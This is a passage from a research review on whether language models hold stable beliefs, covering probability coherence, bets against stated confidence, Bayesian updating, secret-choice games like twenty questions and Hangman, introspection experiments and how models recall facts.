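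*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for information that a model's stated probability leaves out. If the probability reflects all the information the model has about whether a patient is ill, then also learning the model's diagnosis shouldn't help predict the illness. In four medical tasks, the diagnosis added a little information for every model, though less for stronger ones. Using it reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

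Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers, which predicted the answers no better than one. This result is compatible with the finding by Chawla and colleagues that models often act as if they had several rankings, because those rankings can change from one answer to the next, while both of Smolin and Wilder's numbers stay fixed for a case. Their method would treat a model's switching between rankings as noise.

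### How much depends on the reasoning

Some of the noise comes from the reasoning, which differs each time the model writes it. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases per domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each case. The prompt asked how likely the event was but did not ask for a number. The researchers then sampled five stated probabilities after each passage, or 750 per model and domain.

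If the passage makes no difference, answers that follow the same passage should be no more alike than answers that follow different ones. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between passages about one case and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among answers that share a passage. It was typically around 0.5. About half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a given patient therefore came from which reasoning it happened to write.

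This figure leaves out differences between patients. If a model's answers about one patient all lie between 0.28 and 0.32, half of the variation among them is a tiny amount. The figure also comes from two models that are not among the strongest tested.

In a follow-up, the researchers sampled 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. Answers predicted each other best when they followed the same passage, sometimes by a wide margin, but they usually predicted each other to some extent even when they followed different passages. An instance therefore has an estimate that is partly its own and partly shared by every instance of the model that reads the same case.

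### One estimate without a stored answer

The strongest models have to construct an estimate for each patient, and they do so afresh for each of the 16 prompts, because the patient's profile first reaches them in the prompt. Their weights may well store the fact that kidney disease becomes more common with age, but they are very unlikely to store a verdict on this particular 70-year-old, or on whether Jamie is a werewolf in one particular game. The results are therefore good evidence that the models construct similar estimates each time, not that they retrieve a stored belief about each patient. Storage is more plausible for some of the survey experiments, whose results could have been in the training text.

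The branching experiment also suggests that the model constructs its answers when asked. If it were only retrieving a number, the passage it had just written should make little difference, unless the reasoning overrode the number. But once a passage is in the context, later answers can draw on it. For example, a remark that the patient's risk seems modest would shift all of them in the same direction.

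The design doesn't establish that the model ever computes anything like $z$. Sixteen separate calculations that weigh age and blood pressure in much the same way would produce the same data without using a shared estimate. An interpretationist can accept this and still attribute the belief to the model, since the attribution predicts what the model does. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal representations would first need to find such a representation in the activations.

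### Probabilities that do not fit together

Smolin and Wilder test whether answers about one event agree. A stricter test is whether a model's probabilities for different events obey the laws of probability, and models have done worse on it.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For any events $A$ and $B$,

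$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

The models' answers didn't add up to zero. They were further off in expressions with more terms to add than to subtract, as people's answers are. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which the underlying probabilities are coherent and the answers are not. Suppose someone with an underlying probability $\theta$ imagines $N$ examples, counts how many fit, and pulls the result towards 0.5 as a precaution against small samples. The average answer is

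$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull (it is unrelated to the slope above). With $N = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, underlying probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become answers of 0.35, 0.275 and 0.5. The underlying numbers satisfy the equation exactly, but the answers miss by 0.125.

A model could therefore give incoherent answers even if it had one coherent set of estimates. It could also give them if it had no such set, since a model that answered 0.5 to everything would err in the same direction. Zhu and Griffiths also told the models to reply with only a number, which ruled out the reasoning that Smolin and Wilder asked for.

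Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven much newer models a harder test and let them reason. Suppose a model gives a dry summer a probability of 0.4, and gives a low Danube 0.7 if the summer is dry and 0.1 if it isn't. Its overall probability for a low Danube should then be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. If it gives 0.5 when asked directly, that answer is inconsistent with its other three probabilities. In Potash's cases, the model has to infer the equivalent of the dry summer from records, for example whether a news source is careful, based on its past reports. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation.

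The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their ingredients by less than 2 percentage points on average. Other models did worse. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that come and go with the wording from gaps that persist. The results are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%:

| Model | Average gap | Variation with wording | Persistent gap |
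|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap, as it does for DeepSeek, because it gives extra weight to large errors and uses only a subset of the questions.

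GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, apparently for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, as one would expect if it constructs its answers unstably. Many of Gemini's gaps persist across wordings, which suggests that it estimates the direct answer and the ingredients in ways that are each fairly repeatable but inconsistent with each other. This contrast is tentative because the uncertainty ranges for the two models' persistent gaps overlap. Still, a model can give much the same answer to a question in every wording and contradict that answer when asked about the question's parts.

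### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a more direct conflict between the probabilities models state and the bets they make. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event 60% should bet on it if the market's probability is 40% and against it if the market's probability is 80%. No model's bets matched its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models' bets often contradicted their stated probabilities more than half the time.

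Most of the models understood the task. When the market gave a fair coin a 25% or 75% chance of landing heads, every model except Gemma 2 9B picked the right side. The reluctance to bet that Smolin and Wilder observed wouldn't explain the result either, because it should lead a model to bet little or nothing rather than back the opposite side.

The market's probability may explain part of the mismatch between the models' bets and their stated estimates. A model that estimated 60% before learning that the market's probability was 80% has a good reason to raise its estimate. If it moves all the way to 80%, neither side of the bet looks better, and a trivial consideration could decide which one it takes. Pal and colleagues told the models to bet in line with their beliefs, but a model's belief when it bet may have differed from the one it stated earlier in a different context.

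Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched more when their stated confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. Their methods of measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. One result favours the first explanation, at least for bets. When the researchers changed how the models should value money, the direction of the bets hardly changed, with a correlation of around 90%. Something about each question other than the stated probability was consistently steering the bets.

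### Updating on evidence

A model with a single estimate should also revise it sensibly. Suppose it gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and then learns something that it considers four times as likely if the hypothesis is true, say 0.8 against 0.2. Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63.$$

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from such updates. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian results, while with others the model seemed to rely on a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often did better on the task. If the model wrongly judges the evidence to be four times as likely under the hypothesis, correct arithmetic will carry that mistake into the answer, and a direct judgment of 0.5 may be closer to the truth.

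This makes incoherence harder to interpret. If a model's final answer doesn't follow from the numbers it gives when asked for each one separately, the model may be using information that those numbers leave out. If so, it didn't construct its final answer from them.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' theorem when they answer without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact update when the problem supplied the starting probabilities and the rules, and with code they approximated updates that have no exact formula.

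### Answering the same question again and again

In *From Drift to Coherence* (ICML, 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested models without giving them new evidence. They used predictive resampling, in which a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times with all its earlier answers in the context. After each answer, they read the probabilities for the next one directly from the model.

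They were looking for the martingale property, which holds if a model's probabilities don't drift in a predictable direction. Individual answers may push a probability up or down, but the pushes have to cancel on average. If $\theta_n$ stands for the model's probabilities after $n$ answers, then for any number $k$ of further answers

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{first } n \text{ answers}] = \theta_n.$$

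Suppose the model gives "Nile" a probability of 0.6 and "Danube" 0.4. If saying "Nile" raises the probability of "Nile" to 0.7 and saying "Danube" lowers it to 0.45, the average afterwards is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, and the property holds. If saying "Danube" lowers it to 0.3 instead, the average falls to 0.54. The model would then predictably become less sure of "Nile", on average, just from giving its own answers, so 0.6 was not a stable estimate.

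The same reasoning applies to real evidence, since a rational agent that expects to become more confident should already be more confident. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models failed to meet this standard because they overreacted to new data.

When Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift shrank when the researchers seeded the context with a few answers they had collected by asking the question normally several times. They suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't access immediately. This resembles Plott's view that people discover their preferences with practice, and it faces the same objection, because the probabilities could also level off as the model adapts to its own answers. Kim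 and colleagues also describe this feedback loop as a possible cause.

The researchers' accuracy figures are also evidence against a hidden true belief. On the commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when they averaged over long strings of answers without seeds. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78%. The instruction to write a string of letters seems to have disrupted the model, and this unusual format may have caused some of the drift.

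Passing the test wouldn't show that a belief existed beforehand either. A model could pick "Nile" with probability 0.6 and then repeat its first answer forever. Its probability for "Nile" would go to 1 in 60% of runs and to 0 in the rest, so the average would stay at 0.6. This satisfies the martingale property exactly, even though the model only picked an answer at random and repeated it.

### How much model strength explains

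Smolin and Wilder tested several models newer than those in the discouraging studies. The models Zhu and Griffiths tested are now very old, those of Pal and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and Kim and colleagues used only two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Comparisons within studies also suggest that more capable models are more coherent. Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models were more coherent, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) found the same for updates on evidence across five families of models trained only to predict text.

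A model's strength only partly explains how consistently it acts on its confidence. Across the experiments by Pal and colleagues, the correlation between task performance and this consistency averaged 0.51, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Samanta (2026) found in *BayesBench* that larger models were better at inferring hidden structure from evidence, but that this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

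The studies also differ in whether models could reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder required reasoning in every prompt, Zhu and Griffiths forbade it, and Kim and colleagues had models answer with only a letter. Some of the apparent effect of strength could therefore be an effect of reasoning. But models that reason more aren't always more coherent. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM used 4,400 to 7,200 and were less coherent.

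These studies disagree partly because they required different things. A model could bet, rate and decide as if a low Danube had a probability of 0.5, and so pass Smolin and Wilder's test, while its answers about dry summers implied 0.34. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of split in their medical tasks, where the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not reliably have probabilities that were consistent with each other, and no model was always the most coherent. The strongest models in Potash's study came close to coherence on short, self-contained problems. None of these studies tested models that strong on the bets Pal and colleagues used, in which the model can see the market's estimate and has to draw on everything it knows about an open question.

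## Asking a model to choose something secretly

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If a user asks a language model to think of a river, it will usually reply that it has one in mind. The weights don't change during a conversation, so any choice the model has made must be in the context or the activations.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model in this position hasn't chosen anything and produces each answer on the spot to fit the answers it has already given. They base this on chat programs that let the user regenerate the latest reply. Suppose the user gives up and the model says its river was the Danube. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name the Rhine, which fits the earlier answers just as well. A person who had the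 Danube in mind from the start would have no reason to switch.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise. It compares the game to physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise" version, in which nobody chooses an object at the start and one gradually emerges from the questions.

An observer cannot tell from finished games, however many they watch, whether a player picked at the start or put off the choice. Suppose a player is equally likely to pick any of ten rivers, four of them in Asia. A player who has already picked will answer "Is it in Asia?" with yes 40% of the time. A player who puts off the choice can also say yes 40% of the time, and then consider only the four Asian rivers. The difference appears only if someone returns to the same point in the same game and asks again, which is possible with a model but not with a person.

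### A sum that has to equal one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They define latent state persistence as the ability to choose something, keep it over several turns and work with it without writing it into the context. In their first game, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to $n$, and a scripted reply says that it has. The user then asks whether the number is, say, 4. Huang and colleagues asked about every number from 1 to $n$, with 200 separate games for each.

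Suppose the model chose a number $x$ before the question and answers honestly. It then says yes to "Is it $i$?" exactly when $x = i$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x = i) = 1.$$

The model may pick some numbers more often than others. If it picks 7 in 60% of games, the other numbers share the remaining 40%. The sum is still 1, as long as the choice doesn't depend on which number the user later asks about.

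With ten numbers, the 17 models scored as follows:

| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-Mini | 0.205 |
| The other 11, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.045 or less |

Seven models scored 0, meaning that in all 2,000 attempts they denied having chosen the number they were asked about. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models answer no without consulting a hidden number, because any one guess is probably wrong.

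A sum other than 1 shows that the model either had not chosen or did not answer accurately. For example, a model that chose a number and always denied it would score 0. If a model has chosen but answers each question wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, the sum becomes $1 + (n-2)\varepsilon$, which is 1.4 for ten numbers and a 5% error rate. LLaMA 405B's sum of 1.195 is therefore only weak evidence that it had not chosen.

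A sum of 1 doesn't show that the model has chosen a number either. With ten numbers, a model that says yes at random a tenth of the time would also have a sum of 1. The August version of GPT-4o seems to have come close to 1 by luck, because its sum varies widely with how many numbers it can choose from. With three numbers, it said yes to an average of 2.18 of them. The sum was 0.92 for seven numbers, 2.03 for nine and 0.08 for twenty.

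### Contradictions in a longer game

Huang and colleagues' second game is closer to twenty questions. The user asks how the model's secret object compares with others, for example whether it is heavier than an elephant. The questions cover volume, length, weight, density and hardness, and the researchers ranked 60 reference objects on these properties in advance. A game ends after 250 questions, or earlier if no object could fit all the answers, as when the answers make the object heavier than an elephant but lighter than a cat.

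A player with an object in mind only has to compare it with the one in the question. A player without one has to check each new answer against all the previous answers, which gets harder as the game goes on. Huang and colleagues therefore expected models to contradict themselves sooner or later. They ran 200 games in each condition:

| Model and condition | Average questions before a contradiction | Games with no contradiction |
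|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 41.4 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, given the rankings | 55.3 | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, told its object at every step | 68.3 | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o, given both | 87.8 | 27.5% |

They conclude that the main obstacle is keeping a hidden object in place, but the fourth row makes this hard to accept. There, GPT-4o saw the name of its object at every step, so it didn't have to remember it. It still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games, and on average slightly sooner than when it had no object. When it had the rankings as well, it failed in 145. Failing to retain the object therefore can't be the whole cause and, based on these figures, may be a fairly small part of it.

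A single contradiction in 250 questions is also enough to fail the test, so a 0.62% chance of contradiction at each question would produce the 21% pass rate, since $(1-0.0062)^{250} \approx 0.21$. Some of the rankings are debatable too. The density ranking lists plastic as denser than water, although many plastics float, so a model could describe its object correctly and still fail.

### Why identical games cannot hide different choices

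Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, reaches a firmer result by reasoning from how models work. A prompt lists ten options, tells the model to choose one secretly, and asks it to reply only "DONE". Every game has the same text up to this point, so any choice in the activations must also be the same. If the model later names option 3 in one game and option 7 in another, the difference arose only when the software sampled the answer.

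Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already chosen. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem, because the question "Which option did you choose?" adds words to the context, and the model computes its answer from activations that didn't exist before the question.

The argument doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so it applies to current models as well as GPT-4o, but it requires the contexts to match exactly. If a model writes its own acknowledgement, it might say "Okay, I have one" in one game and "Ready when you are" in the next, and the activations could then favour different rivers. Shkolnikov prevented this by scripting the reply.

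Shkolnikov tested whether the later question could reveal a secret choice if Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B had one. The models' answers were spread across the ten options when they were only told to choose secretly. After Shkolnikov added to the instructions that the secret choice for this game was option 8, they gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option. When asked separately for the chosen option's value instead of its position in the list, they answered correctly in all 160 cases.

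So the question detects a choice when the context contains one, and bad wording can't explain the scattered answers in the first condition. Shkolnikov also takes the result to show that models reliably retain a hidden choice once it exists, but the choice was hidden only from the other player. It was in the text, where the model could copy it, so the control provides little evidence about whether a model could keep an unwritten choice in its activations.

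### Reading later answers as earlier beliefs

Shkolnikov's criticism here is mainly of *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Luo, Xu and colleagues had one model secretly pick one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and then answer yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each turn, they copied the conversation into a side branch, asked "What is the specific target's index you selected?", and discarded the branch. They treat the answer as the model's internal belief at that turn, and the drift rate is how often the answer changes from one turn to the next.

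GPT-4o's drift rate was 43% with numbers and 23% with named things, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 100% with numbers and 12% with named things. Another model checked the main conversations for contradictions and found none in GPT-4o's. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model can look consistent from outside while its hidden goal keeps changing.

The answering models ran at temperature 0 where possible, so sampling doesn't explain GPT-4o's drift. The drift is explained by deferred commitment, because each side branch shows what the model favours after reading everything up to that turn plus the question about its target. If the model never picked a target, its changing answers don't reflect a change in a stored choice. A changed answer may also be the right response to the game so far. A model that would have named 35 at first, and has since said that its number is even, has to name a different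 number. In Shkolnikov's version of the experiment, the answers changed in much the same way when the context contained no choice, and the drift rate fell to almost zero when the context contained one.

Luo and colleagues' training results also count against their interpretation. When they trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its side-branch answers close to the first one, its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but all of its games still contained contradictions. Training it instead to imitate side-branch answers from games without contradictions reduced the share of games with contradictions to 14%, but the drift rate was still 32%. If the side question revealed a target that also determined the yes-or-no answers, we'd expect training that made either kind of answer more consistent to do the same for the other.

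### Favourites

Shkolnikov's argument rules out choices that vary between games with the same words, but a model could still arrive at the same choice every time. When Huang and colleagues' models did answer yes, it was disproportionately to 7, a number people also tend to pick. GPT-4o's August version answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of games with ten numbers. *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus*, a blog post about randomness in models, reports a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 received the same request for a name about a hundred times and answered "Marcus" every time.

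A model asked to think of a name secretly might reveal "Marcus" every time the user regenerates the reply. Its activations might represent the name as soon as it reads the instruction, or it might arrive at the name only when asked to reveal it, in which case the answer is constructed but stable. Regenerating the reply can't show which of these happened.

Changing the question is more informative. *There is no one there*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment by Gunnar Zarncke in which a Mistral model, running at temperature 0, announced that it had secretly chosen a whole number from 1 to 100. The user then continued the same conversation in two ways, each starting with a different question. The model's answer to one question put the number above 50, and its answer to the other put it at 50 or below. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave incompatible answers. Even a model that just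 had a fixed favourite number should have given compatible answers, unless it misreported that number.

A commenter on the post suggests a more general test, which is to check whether one fixed distribution over the numbers can explain the answers in all the branches. For any set of numbers $A$, a model that has chosen and answers honestly must satisfy

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it in } A\text{?"}) = \sum_{i \in A} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}).$$

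When the August version of GPT-4o was asked about each number from 6 to 10 separately, its probabilities of saying yes added up to 0.94. It should therefore say yes about 94% of the time when asked whether its number is above five. Huang and colleagues asked only about single numbers, so they didn't test this.

Another commenter points out that a model could fail these games even if it can store a number, because it may have no way to pick one at random. Its randomness normally comes from sampling words, and the instruction to stay silent removes that source.

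### Notes that the user cannot see

A model that reasons in writing before it replies can make its choice by sampling. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden monologue naming the object would solve the problem, as would a coded note in the visible conversation. But *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning between turns, so the model may pick a word while reasoning about its first reply and have no record of it when writing the second.

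Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model whose only input is the public conversation cannot both leave its secret undetermined by that conversation and answer consistently with the secret. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached "_ a _ e", which fits both "lake" and "game", and the player guesses the letter g. The host should fill in the g if the word is "game" and say no if it is "lake". The model has the same context in both cases, so it has the same probabilities for its reply and can't be right in both.

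The proof excludes a secret that changes from game to game while the public conversation stays the same. Like Shkolnikov's argument, it has an exception for a model that always picks "lake". Such a model would handle every guess correctly, and a player who didn't know this would still have to consider "game".

They tested four open models, with 50 games per condition. After four turns, they split each game into branches. In one branch, the model had to reveal its word. In each of the others, it had to say whether its word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when their reasoning was discarded, and in 82% to 98% when it was kept in the context. A second game, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness, was harder for some models. Keeping the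 reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's pass rate only from 12% to 16%.

A model that reasons in writing can also give consistent answers without having chosen anything earlier. Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which a person thinks of four numbers, repeats the sequence, moves some numbers around, sets one aside and removes the others until one is left. Whatever the four numbers were, the last one matches the one set aside. When models had to name both without reasoning, the best of them, LLaMA 3.1 405B, gave matching numbers in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, did so in all 150 trials. But the researchers had scripted all the earlier replies, and R1 could have got its perfect score by making up four numbers at the final question and working through the whole trick in its reasoning.

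### Asking whether the model meant it

Earlier activations may still be useful to a model when it reports on itself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models consult them. The model reads a sentence and is asked for the first word that comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Claude usually says it was an accident.

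The model could call "bread" an accident because it rereads the sentence and judges the word an odd response. Or it could draw on its activations from just before the reply. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) discusses how activations can indicate an answer before a model writes it, so they might show that the model was going to write a different word. To find out, Lindsey changed the activations but not the text. Lindsey first measured how the model's activations differ when a prompt asks about bread instead of other things, then added this difference to the activations at the sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. It sometimes claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason for thinking of it.

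Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have this effect, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to explain it. Adding the bread pattern after the reply, at the question about intent, didn't have the effect either. The model's answer to that question therefore depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared.

It is less clear that those activations recorded an intention. The pattern for bread at the sentence may have led the model to process the sentence as if it were related to bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable reply whether or not the model had planned it. The result also fits Shkolnikov's argument, since two conversations with the same words had different activations here only because an experimenter edited the activations in one of them.

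Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar dependence in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They added the pattern for a concept to the model's activations during the first exchange, then stopped and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The injection raised the probability of a yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how earlier activations can reach later ones, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Some of that increase may be general confusion, since the injection also shifted answers to misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

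To play twenty questions from its activations, a model would have to recover which river it had chosen, not just detect that something was there. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. With one prompt, readings from a late layer of Qwen identified "programming" as the injected concept 99.9% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and tend to guess common, concrete words.

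Models can at least keep a word active without writing it. Lindsey told Claude to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and the pattern for aquariums was stronger in its activations than when it was told not to think about them. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had little effect on the words the model wrote. But the instruction named aquariums, so the model could look back at the word at any point. To choose something secretly, a model would have to pick one of several options itself and then recover that choice when the user asks.

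## What a model's activations contain before the question arrives

A fact from training can appear in the activations as soon as the model reads a name, whereas a secret choice would have to arise during the conversation. Later words can't change earlier activations, so if a text begins with "The Danube" and researchers find the river's length in the activations at that name, the model retrieved the length before anyone asked.

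The cleanest test of storage therefore puts the name before the question. Some of the experiments below put part of the question before the name, as in "How long is the Danube?", so they are weaker evidence.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which it completed correctly. The model makes its prediction at the last word of the prompt, so information held at the name can reach the prediction only through attention. The researchers blocked attention from the last word to the name, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier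 layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

From this and further experiments, they describe recall in three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the activations at the last word of its name. They call this enrichment.
2. Information about the relation, such as ownership, passes to the last word of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention from the last word to the name extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

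In a sentence like this one, enrichment can take place before the model knows what the user wants. To measure it, Geva and colleagues took the activations at the name after each layer and converted them into word scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer. They kept the 50 highest-scoring words, $T$, and compared them with $A_s$, the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The attributes rate is

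$$\frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}.$$

For Iron Man, GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". If 24 of its top 50 words appeared in the Wikipedia paragraphs, the rate would be 48%.

At the last word of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Before the first layer, the average of the name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Switching off the small networks in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 reduced the rate in later layers by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The small networks process each position separately, so most of what they add must come from the weights.

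The attributes rate counts related words, which is a looser standard than counting facts. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A high rate is good evidence that the model has loaded many associations with a name, but it doesn't establish that the model has loaded a particular fact, such as that Sukarno governed Indonesia.

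The model still needs the question to select the answer. When attention extracted the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average among the roughly 50,000 words at the name, which is in the top 2% but not enough to single it out. Attention promoted the model's eventual answer to first place in at least one layer for 68.2% of the sentences.

Some facts may not need to be in the activations at the name. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of the attention step linked the name to the answer. A model could store a fact in those weights and use it only after the question arrives.

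### Attributes that the question did not call for

Each attention step has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) measured how much each head raises the score of each possible next word, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads read mostly from the name and extract the same attributes whichever attribute the prompt is about. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball".

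Other heads read mostly from the relation. For "is in the country of", they raise the scores of many countries, and the subject makes little difference. A mixed type does both jobs, and the small networks at the last word also favour answers of the right kind. The model adds up all these contributions. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the scores might be:

| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
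|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Italy ties with Rome on the name alone and with Spain on the relation alone. If these were the only possible words, the totals would give Italy a probability of 84% at temperature 1. The model therefore constructs even this simple answer to a small degree, by combining what it loaded at "Colosseum" with the relation in the prompt.

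"Basketball" doesn't help answer a question about countries, so its presence is hard to explain unless the model loads it whenever it reads the name. However, the heads operate after the question, and the question can affect how strongly they attend to the name. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words.

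Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula can read a particular attribute from the name. If $s$ stands for the activations at the name, their formula for a relation $r$, such as which instrument someone plays, is

$$\beta W_r s + b_r.$$

The result approximates the activations from which the model predicts its next word. The researchers calculated $W_r$ and $b_r$ from eight examples by measuring how small changes to $s$ affect the model's final activations, and $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate the effect. Ordinary probes can learn to solve a task that the model has not solved, but the researchers avoided this weakness by deriving the formula from the model's own behaviour.

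They tested 47 relations, and in 48% of them the formula predicted the same word as the full model for most subjects. They could also run the formula backwards to change the activations for Miles Davis so that the model answered "guitar" instead of "trumpet". But for the chief executives of companies, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. The model may hold those names in a more complicated form, or may retrieve them later.

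When Hernandez and colleagues calculated each formula, they put seven other examples of the same relation before the name. After seven sentences about musicians and their instruments, a model can predict that the next will be about an instrument too. The phrase "Bill Bradley was a" is a better illustration because it mentions neither sport nor education. The formula for sports produced "basketball" from GPT-J's activations, and the one for universities produced Princeton. Both are correct, though this is a single case.

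A model's activations can also contain a different answer from the one it writes. The researchers had GPT-J read a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then complete the sentence when it appeared a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the true answer was the model's top word only 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the activations at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

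### Several routes to the same fact

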